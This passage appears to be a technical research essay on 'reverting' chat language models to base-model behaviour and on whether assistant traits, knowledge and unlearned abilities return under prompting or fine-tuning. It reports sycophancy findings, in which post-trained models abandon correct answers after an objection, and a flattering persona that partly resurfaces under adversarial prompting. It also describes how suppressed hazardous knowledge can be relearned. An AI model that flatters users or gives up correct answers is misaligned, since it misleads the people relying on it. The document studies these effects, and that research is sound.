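Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families showed almost no bias, except for a mild one in the largest Qwen. The chat models mostly favoured the harmless task, though Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful one. The bias generally grew with size, but it was larger in Qwen 2.5 14B than in the 32B version. It was 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.58 for Gemma 3 27B. A bias of 0.58 means that the model gave a 79% chance to the side of a fair coin that led to the harmless task.

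The more a model disliked a harmful task when asked directly, the more that task tended to shift its coin-flip predictions, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. This suggests that the bias comes from the assistant's preferences. Post-training normally computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so it did not directly train the models to expect lucky coin flips. The preferences came to affect predictions of the user's words as a side effect.

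This challenges the idea that removing the assistant only requires changing when the model plays it. The bias appeared even without the chat template, although the text was still laid out as a dialogue. A reverted model could continue every document as it should, and a preference of this kind could still affect what its characters say and do.

A far-reaching bias is not necessarily hard to change. Nguyen also tested chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. The user messages in that training were ordinary requests, but the bias still changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the sports and finance advice reversed it, to −0.14 and −0.17. In Qwen 2.5 14B, rank-32 updates cut it from 0.62 to about 0.11, and even rank-1 updates cut it by about half. The bias seemed harder to change in larger models, since it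 changed least in the 32B Qwen.

The bias also depends on the kind of post-training. Intermediate checkpoints released by the developer show that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired it during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages with different data and never acquired the bias.

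Nobody seems to have run the coin-flip test on a reverted model. It would take little compute, and because base models from several families score near zero, the result would be informative even when the original base model is unavailable. gpt-oss may be a poor candidate because it is a reasoning model and might have no bias to remove. A reverted Gemma 3 27B would be better.

### What post-training may have erased

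The thin-layer view also implies that the base model's knowledge is still there. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested this using about 100 sets of questions on nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide such losses, because a model that forgets one president's name and learns another's gets the same score.

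On multiple-choice tests, some answers change only because the model was guessing. For questions with k options, they estimated this share from the accuracy before and after training, and subtracted it:

forgetting = share that went from right to wrong − [ (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) ] × (1 − accuracy after)

If accuracy fell from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, for example, the correction would be 2 percentage points.

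Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions). Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and was lower in larger models. Training base models to reason step by step had similar effects, except that forgetting was high on culture questions, at over 20%. Performance on maths and logic improved a good deal.

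These figures probably overstate what the models lost. Harmon and colleagues point out that a model may answer a question wrongly even though it still knows the answer. They gave base models a few worked examples and chat models a direct question, and one maths model failed many questions mainly because it didn't follow the prompt. The measured forgetting therefore includes both knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is harder to elicit.

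A reverted model could help show whether post-training erased the chat model's knowledge or only suppressed it. A researcher could take the questions that the base model got right and the chat model got wrong, revert the chat model on documents that don't contain the answers, and give all three models the same prompts. Any answers that the reverted model recovered must have survived post-training. The others might have been lost in post-training or damaged by the fine-tuning used to revert the model.

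### Which parts should be easy to remove?

The habit of replying to a bare prefix instead of continuing it should be the easiest assistant behaviour to remove. It is a single default, every training document is a counterexample to it, and the dialogue result from LIMA suggests that a few dozen examples can shift such a default. The assistant's formatting and tone should also weaken fairly quickly, since human-written documents differ from them throughout. But they affect many small word choices, so traces could remain after the model stops replying.

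The assistant character is harder to classify, because work on the Assistant Axis suggests that models drift out of it easily but also that much of it existed before post-training. A reverted model should no longer play the assistant by default, but it should still be able to portray a helpful person when the text calls for one.

The evidence conflicts most over preferences, such as a preference for harmless tasks. If elasticity is right, they should fade along with everything else that post-training added. The coin-flip results suggest that they could outlast the habit of replying, because they also affect the model's predictions about other people and because training on ordinary web pages rarely tests them. The narrow fine-tuning experiments show that a small update can shift these preferences, but their training data pushed the assistant towards bad behaviour, which FineWeb mostly doesn't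 do.

Skills that the model gained in post-training, such as solving maths problems, will probably survive a short fine-tuning run on documents, even if the model no longer uses them by default. Fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that post-training erased, unless the training documents teach it again.

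## Does the assistant come back when the model is prompted?

According to VentureBeat, Morris noticed that gpt-oss-20b-base sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt is formatted as a "Human: … Assistant: …" conversation. The model can also still work through reasoning tasks in OpenAI's original chat template, with some loss in quality. Morris published no figures for either observation, so we don't know how often the chatbot behaviour appears or how much worse the reasoning is.

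In one sample on jxm's model card, the model continues a bare-text greeting as a chat between Tiffani, a 19-year-old who loves to sing, and someone who asks about her favourite song. Neither speaker is an AI, and the model writes both sides, whereas a chat model would write one reply and stop. The original base model might well have done the same, so this behaviour can't be attributed to post-training without comparing the two models.

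### Why the chat template still works

As noted earlier, raw-text training changes the model's behaviour inside the template only as a side effect. A rough formula shows what the size of the side effect depends on. With plain gradient descent, one training step on a document d changes the log-probability of an output y in some other context c by about

Δ log p(y | c) ≈ η × [ ∇log p(y | c) · ∇log p(d) ]

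where η is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the trainable weights. The dot product is large and positive when the same change to the weights would make both the document and the output more likely. It is near zero when the two depend on the weights in unrelated ways, and then training on the document leaves the output alone.

Chat markers are usually special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for the template. Each has its own embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. The markers strongly affect the model's internal activity, which probably keeps the dot product small for many assistant replies. Morris's very low learning rate would have limited the side effects further.

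The words "Human:" and "Assistant:" are ordinary text that appears on some web pages, and many more pages contain interviews and forum threads with a similar layout. Training on documents should therefore affect this layout more than it affects the template. But it won't necessarily discourage the model from answering, because an answer is the right continuation in a web page laid out as questions and answers.

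### What would a base model do inside the template?

A model that has never seen chat markers should make little sense of them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given such prompts. But the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an older Alibaba model, handled its chat template easily. A commenter on the post noted that Alibaba had mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, and suspected that it had done so for Qwen 1.5 too.

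Developers also disagree about when to introduce the markers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes adding them to the instruction data in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. The models kept writing the markers in their output, and their score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The developers removed the template from the midtraining data but kept the instructions. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models whose developers did the opposite and introduced the markers for the assistant's turn in midtraining.

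The ability of gpt-oss-20b-base to still reason inside the template is therefore fairly strong evidence that it has kept something from post-training. This evidence would be weaker if OpenAI introduced the markers before the end of pretraining, or trained on written-out reasoning at that stage, as the Olmo 3 developers did. Outsiders can't check either possibility.

### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

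A chatbot reply after "Human: … Assistant: …" is much weaker evidence that assistant behaviour survived the fine-tuning. Pretraining text includes plays, interviews and customer-service exchanges, and text collected since late 2022 also includes transcripts of conversations with ChatGPT and its rivals. A model that predicts such text well has to write the assistant's reply when a prompt uses this format.

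Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing a description of a helpful assistant and three example questions with polite, well-organised answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' replies to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Base Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple question-and-answer layout and 4.33 with the full prompt, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. Base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with the full prompt, higher than the 4.44 of Mistral's instruction-tuned version.

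In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap when they used the same prompt on MT-Bench, a harder test in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI gave them access to for research, scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the chat version scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the base model's drop came from the prompt, whose examples all ended after one exchange. When they extended the examples to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but its chat version scored 7.73.

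Some base models need no examples. When the software always picked the most probable token, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples, compared with 7.00 with the three examples. Sampling more randomly made the base model much worse but hardly affected the chat model, so comparisons between a reverted model and its base should use the same sampling settings for both.

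Base models also differ widely in how often they answer a question at all. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". Answering every bare question would therefore show that a reverted DeepSeek-V3 had kept its assistant behaviour, but a reverted Qwen2.5 could do the same and still be a perfect copy of its base.

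Chatbot transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because base models from before ChatGPT also behave like assistants. In *base llms refuse too*, three base models in a chat layout refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half, although its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and often claimed not to understand the request, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. A commenter found that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on The Pile, refused 13% of the requests in a plain "User: … Assistant: …" layout, and all of them after the commenter added a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant.

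Human-written text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn roughly how an assistant behaves, while the polished chatbot style probably comes from the transcripts. If a reverted model's base predates ChatGPT, the style of its replies is better evidence of leftover post-training than the fact that it replies. For a recent model such as gpt-oss, even the style could come from pretraining or from chatbot text in FineWeb.

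### How readily does the model give way?

Since a strong enough prompt can turn most base models into assistants, the useful comparison is how much prompting each model needs. We can treat the choice between chat and document as a Bayesian inference:

log-odds of a chat, given the prompt = default log-odds + evidence from the prompt

Suppose that the default is −6 for the original base model and −3 for the reverted model, and that a dialogue layout adds 4 and three example replies add another 5. The numbers are invented, but they show where a difference would be visible:

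| Prompt | Base model acts as assistant | Reverted model acts as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Dialogue layout | 12% | 73% |
| Dialogue layout and three examples | 95% | 99.8% |

When the prompt is bare text, someone reading ten outputs from each model would probably see no assistant behaviour in either. With three examples in the prompt, both models would almost always act as assistants. The dialogue layout easily distinguishes the models because it is enough to make the reverted model act as an assistant, but not the base model.

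This is why Morris's "sometimes" means little without a rate for the original base model, even though the layout he tried is probably the most informative one. If the original model would have played the chatbot in 10% of cases and gpt-oss-20b-base does so in 60%, the fine-tuning only partly changed the default. If both rates are 30%, there is no added assistant behaviour left to remove.

### Switching the template on and off

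*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the effects of the weights and the chat template on one assistant habit, disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings". The study used eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model produced ten outputs for each of ten prompts that invited it to describe itself. Base models made such disclaimers in 12% of outputs. Chat models made them in 36% of outputs when prompted with plain text and 53% when prompted inside the template.

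Of the 41-point difference in this habit between base models on plain text and chat models in the template, 24 points remained when Maczan removed the template. Leaving out the template therefore doesn't turn a chat model into its base. Chat models on plain text also claimed feelings more often than base models did (15% against 5.5%), although they almost never did inside the template (1%).

The same prompts could measure how much of the habit survives in a reverted model:

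share left = (reverted rate − base rate) / (chat rate − base rate)

with all three rates from plain text. Using Maczan's averages, a reverted model that made disclaimers in 18% of outputs would have kept a quarter of the habit. A researcher could calculate the share inside the template too, but would first have to run the base model there, which Maczan did not do.

Maczan also compared the models' internal activity by averaging it at a middle layer for each pair and drawing a line from the base model on plain text to the chat model in its template. The chat model on plain text was on average 38% of the way along this line. A fully reverted model on plain text should be close to 0%. But training on FineWeb could also move a model away from the line, so its distance from the line matters as well. Maczan treats this measurement as supporting evidence only, because the line reflects every difference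 between the two conditions.

### Post-training data behind the markers

The template can also reveal a model's post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it generate the rest. They searched the model's 939,000 published instruction-tuning examples for the closest match to each output, using embeddings that score similarity of meaning (1 means identical). The closest matches scored 0.892 on average, compared with 0.857 when the prompt was only the start-of-text token.

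The difference looks small, partly because almost any text will resemble something among 939,000 examples. But one output reproduced a multiple-choice maths question from the training set, with the same calculation and slightly different options. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model associates the template with post-training data because the markers appeared only at that stage.

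A reverted model can be tested for memorised post-training examples without anyone having to judge whether its outputs sound like an assistant. A researcher could revert OLMo 2 13B with raw documents, prompt it with the opening markers, and count the outputs whose similarity to a post-training example scores above 0.95, the threshold Barbero and colleagues use for memorisation. The base model would need the same test, since similar examples sometimes appear in midtraining data. After raw-text training, the model would probably still produce many close matches when prompted with the markers. It would be a worse sign if it also produced more matches than the base model when given only the start-of-text token, because the fine-tuning directly trains the model on what to write there. The test requires published post-training data, so it won't work for gpt-oss.

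### Traces in bare text and in follow-up questions

For gpt-oss, the topics of the model's output may be more useful. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave chat models short openings such as "Actually," with no chat template. Programming made up 27.1% of the gpt-oss models' output and mathematics 24.6%. The most common topic for Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. One gpt-oss sample contains a plan for solving a problem and a guess that the problem comes from a competition, and it reads much like a reasoning model's working. When Kwon and Zou put the openings inside a chat template, the output was often a question about what the user wanted.

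Running the same openings through gpt-oss-20b-base would show whether the preference for code and maths survived Morris's fine-tuning. If half of the output were still code and maths, the fine-tuning would have left that preference mostly unchanged. A more ordinary mix of topics would be harder to interpret, because the original base model may have had the same preference if its pretraining data were largely synthetic.

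In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base and post-trained models multiple-choice questions, in plain text and in a chat format, and followed each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers that the models had held equally firmly.

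A reverted model that gives up its answer after an objection, as a chat model does, has probably kept this habit from post-training. The objection must come after the answer, because base models also defer to a claim included in the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. The original base model is still worth testing, since Yao and colleagues cite another study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time.

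### A graded set of prompts

Nobody seems to have compared a reverted model with its base on prompts of increasing strength. A reasonable set would run from bare text to the full template:

| Prompt | What a base model tends to do | What it would show if the reverted model acted as an assistant more often |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of an article, cut off mid-sentence | Continues the article | The old default is still strong |
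| A bare question | Adds more questions or answers, depending on its pretraining | The model still tends to take questions for messages |
| Dialogue between two named people | Writes both parts | The assistant's character affects other speakers |
| "Human: … Assistant: …" with one question | Often answers, with varying skill | Training weakened the default but did not return it to the base model's level |
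| The same layout after three example exchanges | Answers well, then does worse on follow-ups | Little from the first answer, more from follow-ups and objections |
| Full chat template | Often writes nonsense, unless it saw the markers in pretraining | Post-training behaviour survives behind the markers |

The chat model, the reverted model and the base model should each produce at least a hundred outputs at every level. It would help to record separately whether the model answers, whether it speaks as an AI, and whether it stops after its own turn. Tiffani's chat would count as answering but not as speaking as an AI. The scoring should also concentrate on the start of each reply, because almost any base model will continue in the same style once a reply has begun "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2's base and chat versions had the same first choice for 77.7%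 of the tokens in the chat model's replies, and that the differences were largest near the beginning.

After raw-text training, the reverted model will most likely match its base closely on articles but differ greatly from it inside the template. That difference would hardly matter to someone who uses the model only to continue documents. A difference on "Human: … Assistant: …" prompts would matter more, because novels, interviews and forum threads can contain similar layouts, so the assistant could appear in ordinary use. The reverted model might also act as an assistant less often than its base when the prompt contains three examples, which would mean that the training had damaged an ability of the base model.

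If the model was fine-tuned inside the chat template, leftover assistant behaviour would be more likely to appear under a different system message or, if the model's weights are open, on text without the template.

For gpt-oss-20b-base, outsiders can run only the first two of the three models. The results would show how much the fine-tuning changed the model at each level, but not how much it still differs from the third. Another company's base model can't substitute for the third, because some base models answer every bare question and others rarely do.

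## Does the assistant come back after further training?

Someone who downloads a reverted model may want to train it again rather than prompt it, perhaps to write in one author's style or to build a new assistant. VentureBeat quotes Morris as saying of gpt-oss-20b-base that "we basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". If that were literally true, turning the model back into an assistant would take as much training as turning OpenAI's original base model into one.

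No study seems to have measured how quickly assistant behaviour returns when a reverted model is fine-tuned again. The closest evidence comes from experiments in turning ordinary base models into assistants with very little training, and from attempts to restore an ability after removing it from a model.

### How little it takes to make an assistant

Instruction tuning normally trains a model on requests paired with good replies. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and Llama 2 7B, on the replies alone, so a model might see a recipe but not the request for it. This "response tuning" teaches p(reply) instead of p(reply | request). Hewitt ran it as an extreme check and expected the resulting model to write nonsense.

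The response-tuned models followed instructions anyway. The researchers scored them with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. They compared each model with a similar one that had received ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, so a win rate of 50% would mean that leaving out the requests did no harm. The response-tuned models won more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the original base models.

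Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason. After a request, a base model is already more likely to produce a good reply to it than a good reply to a different request, but it is most likely to produce other text, such as more questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a 98% probability to more questions, 1.8% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.2% to a good answer about something else. If training makes everything that looks like a reply 500 times as likely relative to the questions, the recipe rises to 82%, and the questions and the irrelevant answer end up at about 9% each. The model then usually follows the instruction, even though its training data didn't match replies to requests.

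They then fine-tuned separate models on five narrow tasks whose training data looked nothing like general-purpose replies: writing short Python programs from descriptions, solving school maths problems, writing poems from titles, writing recipes from titles, and generating chess games from the players' ratings. On general requests, many of these models beat an instruction-tuned opponent far more often than the base models did, though training on chess had little effect. The maths model usually answered a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe, and the poetry model did not answer every request with a poem.

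This matters for the in-template format, which is itself a narrow task. Training base models to write poems from their titles made them better at following general instructions, and that task is nearly the same as writing a document from its opening. A chat model fine-tuned on 1,000 document openings might therefore continue a document when given an opening but still write a recipe when asked for one. Nasr and colleagues tested their models on document openings, which would not reveal this.

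Assistant behaviour could also return by accident in a model reverted with raw text. Someone who fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b-base to write poems from titles might find that it also answered questions. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a model to one task to test it as they would a general chatbot, because it may behave like one when users send it something unexpected.

### Three rules instead of training

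Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions without training it at all. They wrote about 20 lines of Python that score every token in the vocabulary, turned the scores into probabilities, and multiplied these by the base model's own:

p(token | text) = p_base(token | text) × p_rules(token | text) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A token with a score of s becomes e^s times as likely relative to a token with a score of zero, so the effect of each rule is easy to calculate:

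| Rule | Score | Effect relative to a token with score zero |
|---|---|---|
| End the reply | The end-of-text token gains 15 × i/250 at token i, up to i = 250 | About 1,800 times as likely at token 125, and 3.3 million times at token 250 |
| Avoid certain tokens | For example, −4 for an opening angle bracket | About 55 times less likely |
| Avoid repetition | −1.5 for each token already in the reply | About 4.5 times less likely |

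Each rule corrects a tendency of base models. They tend to keep writing long after a reply should have ended. They also copy the prompt's formatting, including the angle brackets around the speaker labels, or produce stock phrases such as "I don't know". Even when they start with a sensible sentence, they often follow it with variations of the same sentence.

With all three rules, Llama 2 7B beat a version of itself instruction-tuned on the LIMA data about 24% of the time, well short of response tuning. The researchers chose the rules by hand after seeing what went wrong, so some human knowledge of good replies went into them. But the rules contain nothing about recipes or what any request means, so the base model must have supplied all of that knowledge.

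### An assistant with frozen weights

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity while it runs:

h′ = h + v

Here h is the activity at one point in the network, and v is the same for every token and every prompt. Researchers often calculate v by comparing the model's activity in two contrasting situations. The post's vectors were instead trained with the usual next-token loss on conversations from an Allen Institute for AI instruction-tuning dataset, with the model's weights fixed.

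The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers. One vector per layer came to about 92,000 trainable numbers. Three per layer worked best and came to about 276,000, which is less than 0.01% of the model's size. Training took between 15 minutes and 3 hours on a consumer graphics card.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 short tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and ending the turn properly. With the better vectors, the base model scored close to Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-4B and consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. Its main weakness was sometimes failing to stop and writing the user's next message too. With one set of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its original strength, the model typically lasted six to eight exchanges before doing this. A set trained on only 100 conversations, repeated 15 times,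 seems to have scored higher, but the author found it worse in use.

A vector that is the same for every prompt can't contain the answers to particular questions, so the base model must already have been able to produce them. Qwen may be an unusually easy case, though, because earlier Qwen models were pretrained partly on instruction data. The test was also small, and it didn't measure refusals or how the model responds when a user objects to its answer.

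If ordinary base models turn into assistants this easily, we should expect a reverted model to do so too, even if nothing is left of its post-training. So if 100 conversations brought the assistant back in gpt-oss-20b-base, that would be very weak evidence that effects of its post-training had remained, because the original base model might also have needed only 100.

### Comparing relearning speed

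Better evidence would come from training the reverted model and its true base on the same examples and comparing how many each one needs. Let N(s) be the smallest number of examples after which a model reaches a score of s on some test of assistant behaviour. Then define

speed-up(s) = N_base(s) / N_reverted(s)

A speed-up of 1 means the reverted model relearns at the same speed as the base model learns. A speed-up well above 1 means something from post-training has survived and makes relearning faster. A value below 1 suggests that training on documents has damaged an ability the base model had.

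The numbers in this example are invented. The score is the share of plain requests that a model answers as an assistant.

| Training conversations | True base model | Reverted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 30 | 35% | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 92% |
| 300 | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 96% |

The base model needs 300 conversations to reach 80% and the reverted model needs 30, a tenfold speed-up. The two models score almost the same before training and after 1,000 conversations, so only the scores in between show that the reverted model has kept something from its earlier assistant training.

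In this example, the two models start at nearly the same score. If the reverted model started at 50%, it would reach 80% sooner partly because it started closer. That head start would still be a leftover, but a prompting test would already have found it. To look for hidden leftovers, a researcher could compare how fast the models learn from the point where both have the same score. The control suggested earlier, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on the same documents, would help show whether the documents themselves affect how fast a model learns.

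The most convincing evidence that the assistant comes back would be the return of a behaviour that the new training examples didn't contain. Poems written from titles would make good training data, because they contain no refusals, step-by-step reasoning or statements about being an AI. If both models were trained on the same poems and only the reverted one started refusing requests again in the chat model's usual words, it could not have learned this from the poems.

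The gap between reverted and pretrained models should be larger for skills that are hard to learn than for the habit of answering. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not get the pretrained version of SmolLM3 above 58.4% on GSM8K. If a reverted SmolLM3 scored 75% after a short run on a few hundred problems, it would almost certainly be drawing on what it learned in post-training.

### A short way back through the weights

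There is a reason to expect a speed-up when the trainer used LoRA. As jxm notes on the model card, gpt-oss-20b-base contains the LoRA update merged into the original weights, so for each matrix that the update changed,

W_reverted = W_chat + BA, and therefore W_chat = W_reverted − BA

An update of the same low rank would turn the reverted model back into exactly OpenAI's chat model, including everything it learned in post-training. Probably no update of that rank would do the same for the true base model, because the chat model was produced from it by much longer training that was probably not restricted to low-rank changes. Fine-tuning the reverted model on a few hundred conversations may not find the update that restores the chat model, but it at least starts close to a fully trained assistant.

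This also affects a method for restoring assistant behaviour without further training. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes taking a base model that has had further pretraining on new text and adding the difference between the original chat and base weights, W_chat − W_base. The updated model regains its ability to follow instructions without any new instruction tuning. In a reverted model, most of that difference is still present, so adding it again gives

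W_reverted + (W_chat − W_base) = W_base + 2 × (W_chat − W_base) + BA

The weights would contain the post-training change twice, which might produce an exaggerated assistant or a broken model. Subtracting BA works better, but anyone with the chat model's weights can just use the chat model. Bringing the assistant back is therefore useful mainly for measuring what is left of it.

### What relearning tests have found

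Researchers already use relearning tests to study unlearning, which is training a model to lose a particular ability, such as recalling facts that could help someone make a weapon. After the ability seems to be gone, they fine-tune the model on examples of it and measure how quickly it comes back. A fast return suggests that unlearning only suppressed the ability.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an idealised version of unlearning. They pretrained a model with about 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, aiming to then remove its knowledge of Korean. They also pretrained a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle shows what perfect removal would look like, because it never learned Korean.

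They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, until the divergence was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights in the same way. They then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the bilingual model's original training data. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the one that recovered the most Korean.

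The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. Although the new network had trained on the same outputs as the bilingual model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues got the same result in a second experiment, which used a model with about 300 million parameters that could do all four arithmetic operations, and an oracle that had never seen multiplication or division.

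The oracle corresponds to the original base model, the bilingual model to the chat model, and Korean to whatever post-training added. Lee and colleagues had the advantage of training directly on the oracle's probabilities. If a model can match its target almost perfectly and still keep a hidden ability, a reverted model could match the base model's distribution almost exactly and still relearn the assistant faster than the base model would learn it. A small divergence is good evidence of how a model behaves now, but not of how it will respond to more training.

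The analogy is limited because learning Korean took a billion tokens, whereas a base model can pick up the habit of answering from a few hundred examples, which leaves much less room for a speed-up. The results probably carry over better to skills that take a long time to teach in post-training. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### Unlearning a character

Unlike Korean and multiplication, which are abilities, the assistant is partly a character. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of six chat models to stop system messages from bringing out one of five characters, such as a flatterer or a rude assistant. They did not test whether the models could relearn the characters. They also meant to keep the helpful assistant, so their aim was close to the opposite of reverting a model.

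Li and colleagues' method, PACE, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates, for example, flattering answers from honest ones. It then trains the model so that a prompt asking for flattery produces activity more like the activity produced by a prompt asking for honesty. A language model graded the answers, and Li and colleagues converted the grades into a forgetting score from 0 (the character dominates every answer) to 100 (no sign of it). The score for the flatterer in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.6 to 100.

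Some of the flattery remained. Another language model tried five times per question to bring it out, adding text before and after each of 50 unchanged questions. Counting only the most flattering of the five answers to each question, the score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. For a character that invents facts, it fell from 90.5 to 70.5. The other three characters stayed above 90. These tests, like those using longer conversations and translated prompts, did not change the edited weights. Li and colleagues list testing after further fine-tuning as future work. Given what Lee and colleagues found, brief fine-tuning on flattering answers might well bring the flatterer back, but nobody has tested this.

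Their study also shows that a damaged model can be mistaken for one that has successfully lost a behaviour. Two older unlearning methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 for removing the rude character from Llama 3.1 8B, but most of the output was so incoherent that the judge could grade only 19 of 250 answers for one method and 3 for the other. Damage from training on documents might also make a reverted model slow to become an assistant in a relearning test, so a researcher should also check that the model still writes coherent text and answers factual questions as well as the base model does.

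### Copying the outputs into a new network

Lee and colleagues based a remedy on the random network's slow relearning. They first suppressed an ability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they used distillation, training a new network (the student) to match the outputs of the resulting model (the teacher). The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up an ability that the teacher never shows.

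One method trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary when it sees the unwanted material. Within ten training steps, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The suppressed abilities returned quickly when the model was trained on them again, but far more slowly if it had first been distilled into a new network, in some cases almost as slowly as in a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

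Training a new network costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the existing one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts from

W_damaged = (1 − α) × W_suppressed + α × β × noise

and then distils the suppressed model's outputs into the damaged network. The setting α controls how much of the old weights to erase, and β scales the random noise. A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute.

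The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a real pretrained model from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used for pretraining. With α at 0.25, the model resisted relearning better, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, accuracy fell to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

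### What distillation would do to a reverted model

Someone could apply the same distillation step to gpt-oss-20b-base by training a new or damaged network to match its predictions on ordinary web pages. Web pages contain no chat markers, so this training would expose the student to almost nothing of the reasoning that still works inside OpenAI's chat template, and the student would probably lack it. Distillation would be less likely to remove a preference that affects how the reverted model continues stories or dialogues, because that preference would show up in the model's predictions and the student would learn it.

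The student would also be much less useful than the reverted model for studying memorisation. Distillation would not teach it a page of a novel that the reverted model can recite unless the distillation data prompted that page. If the data contained the page itself, the student might memorise it from there, and its recitation would no longer show what OpenAI's model had stored.

Distillation would need far more text than Morris's fine-tuning did. With α at 0.6, UNDO needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one. OpenAI hasn't said how much text it used for gpt-oss, but if it were 10 trillion tokens, the same shares would be 2 to 3.5 trillion. Morris used at most 197 million, so distillation would take at least 10,000 times as much. A run as small as Morris's would probably leave the model noticeably worse, as happened with Gemma.

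When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, slower relearning is always better. A substitute for a base model, however, should become an assistant about as easily as the original would, so a model that was harder to turn into an assistant would be a worse copy. Before distillation, it would make sense to measure how much faster a reverted model relearns assistant behaviour than the real base model learns it, using a family with public base and chat versions, such as Llama 3.1. This would take one reverted model and some short fine-tuning runs.

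## When is this method a better choice than the alternatives?

Prefix-completion fine-tuning makes most sense when the developer has not released the base model and the user needs a model that continues text, not an exact copy of the original. The method is best suited to auditing memorised text and least suited to studying the effects of post-training. Some other methods get closer to the base model, but most require weights that people looking for a base model don't have.

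### Auditing memorised text

This method suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model can reproduce a particular text, such as a newspaper article or a medical record. A reverted model can show this without being a close copy of its base, as long as the text was not in the fine-tuning data.

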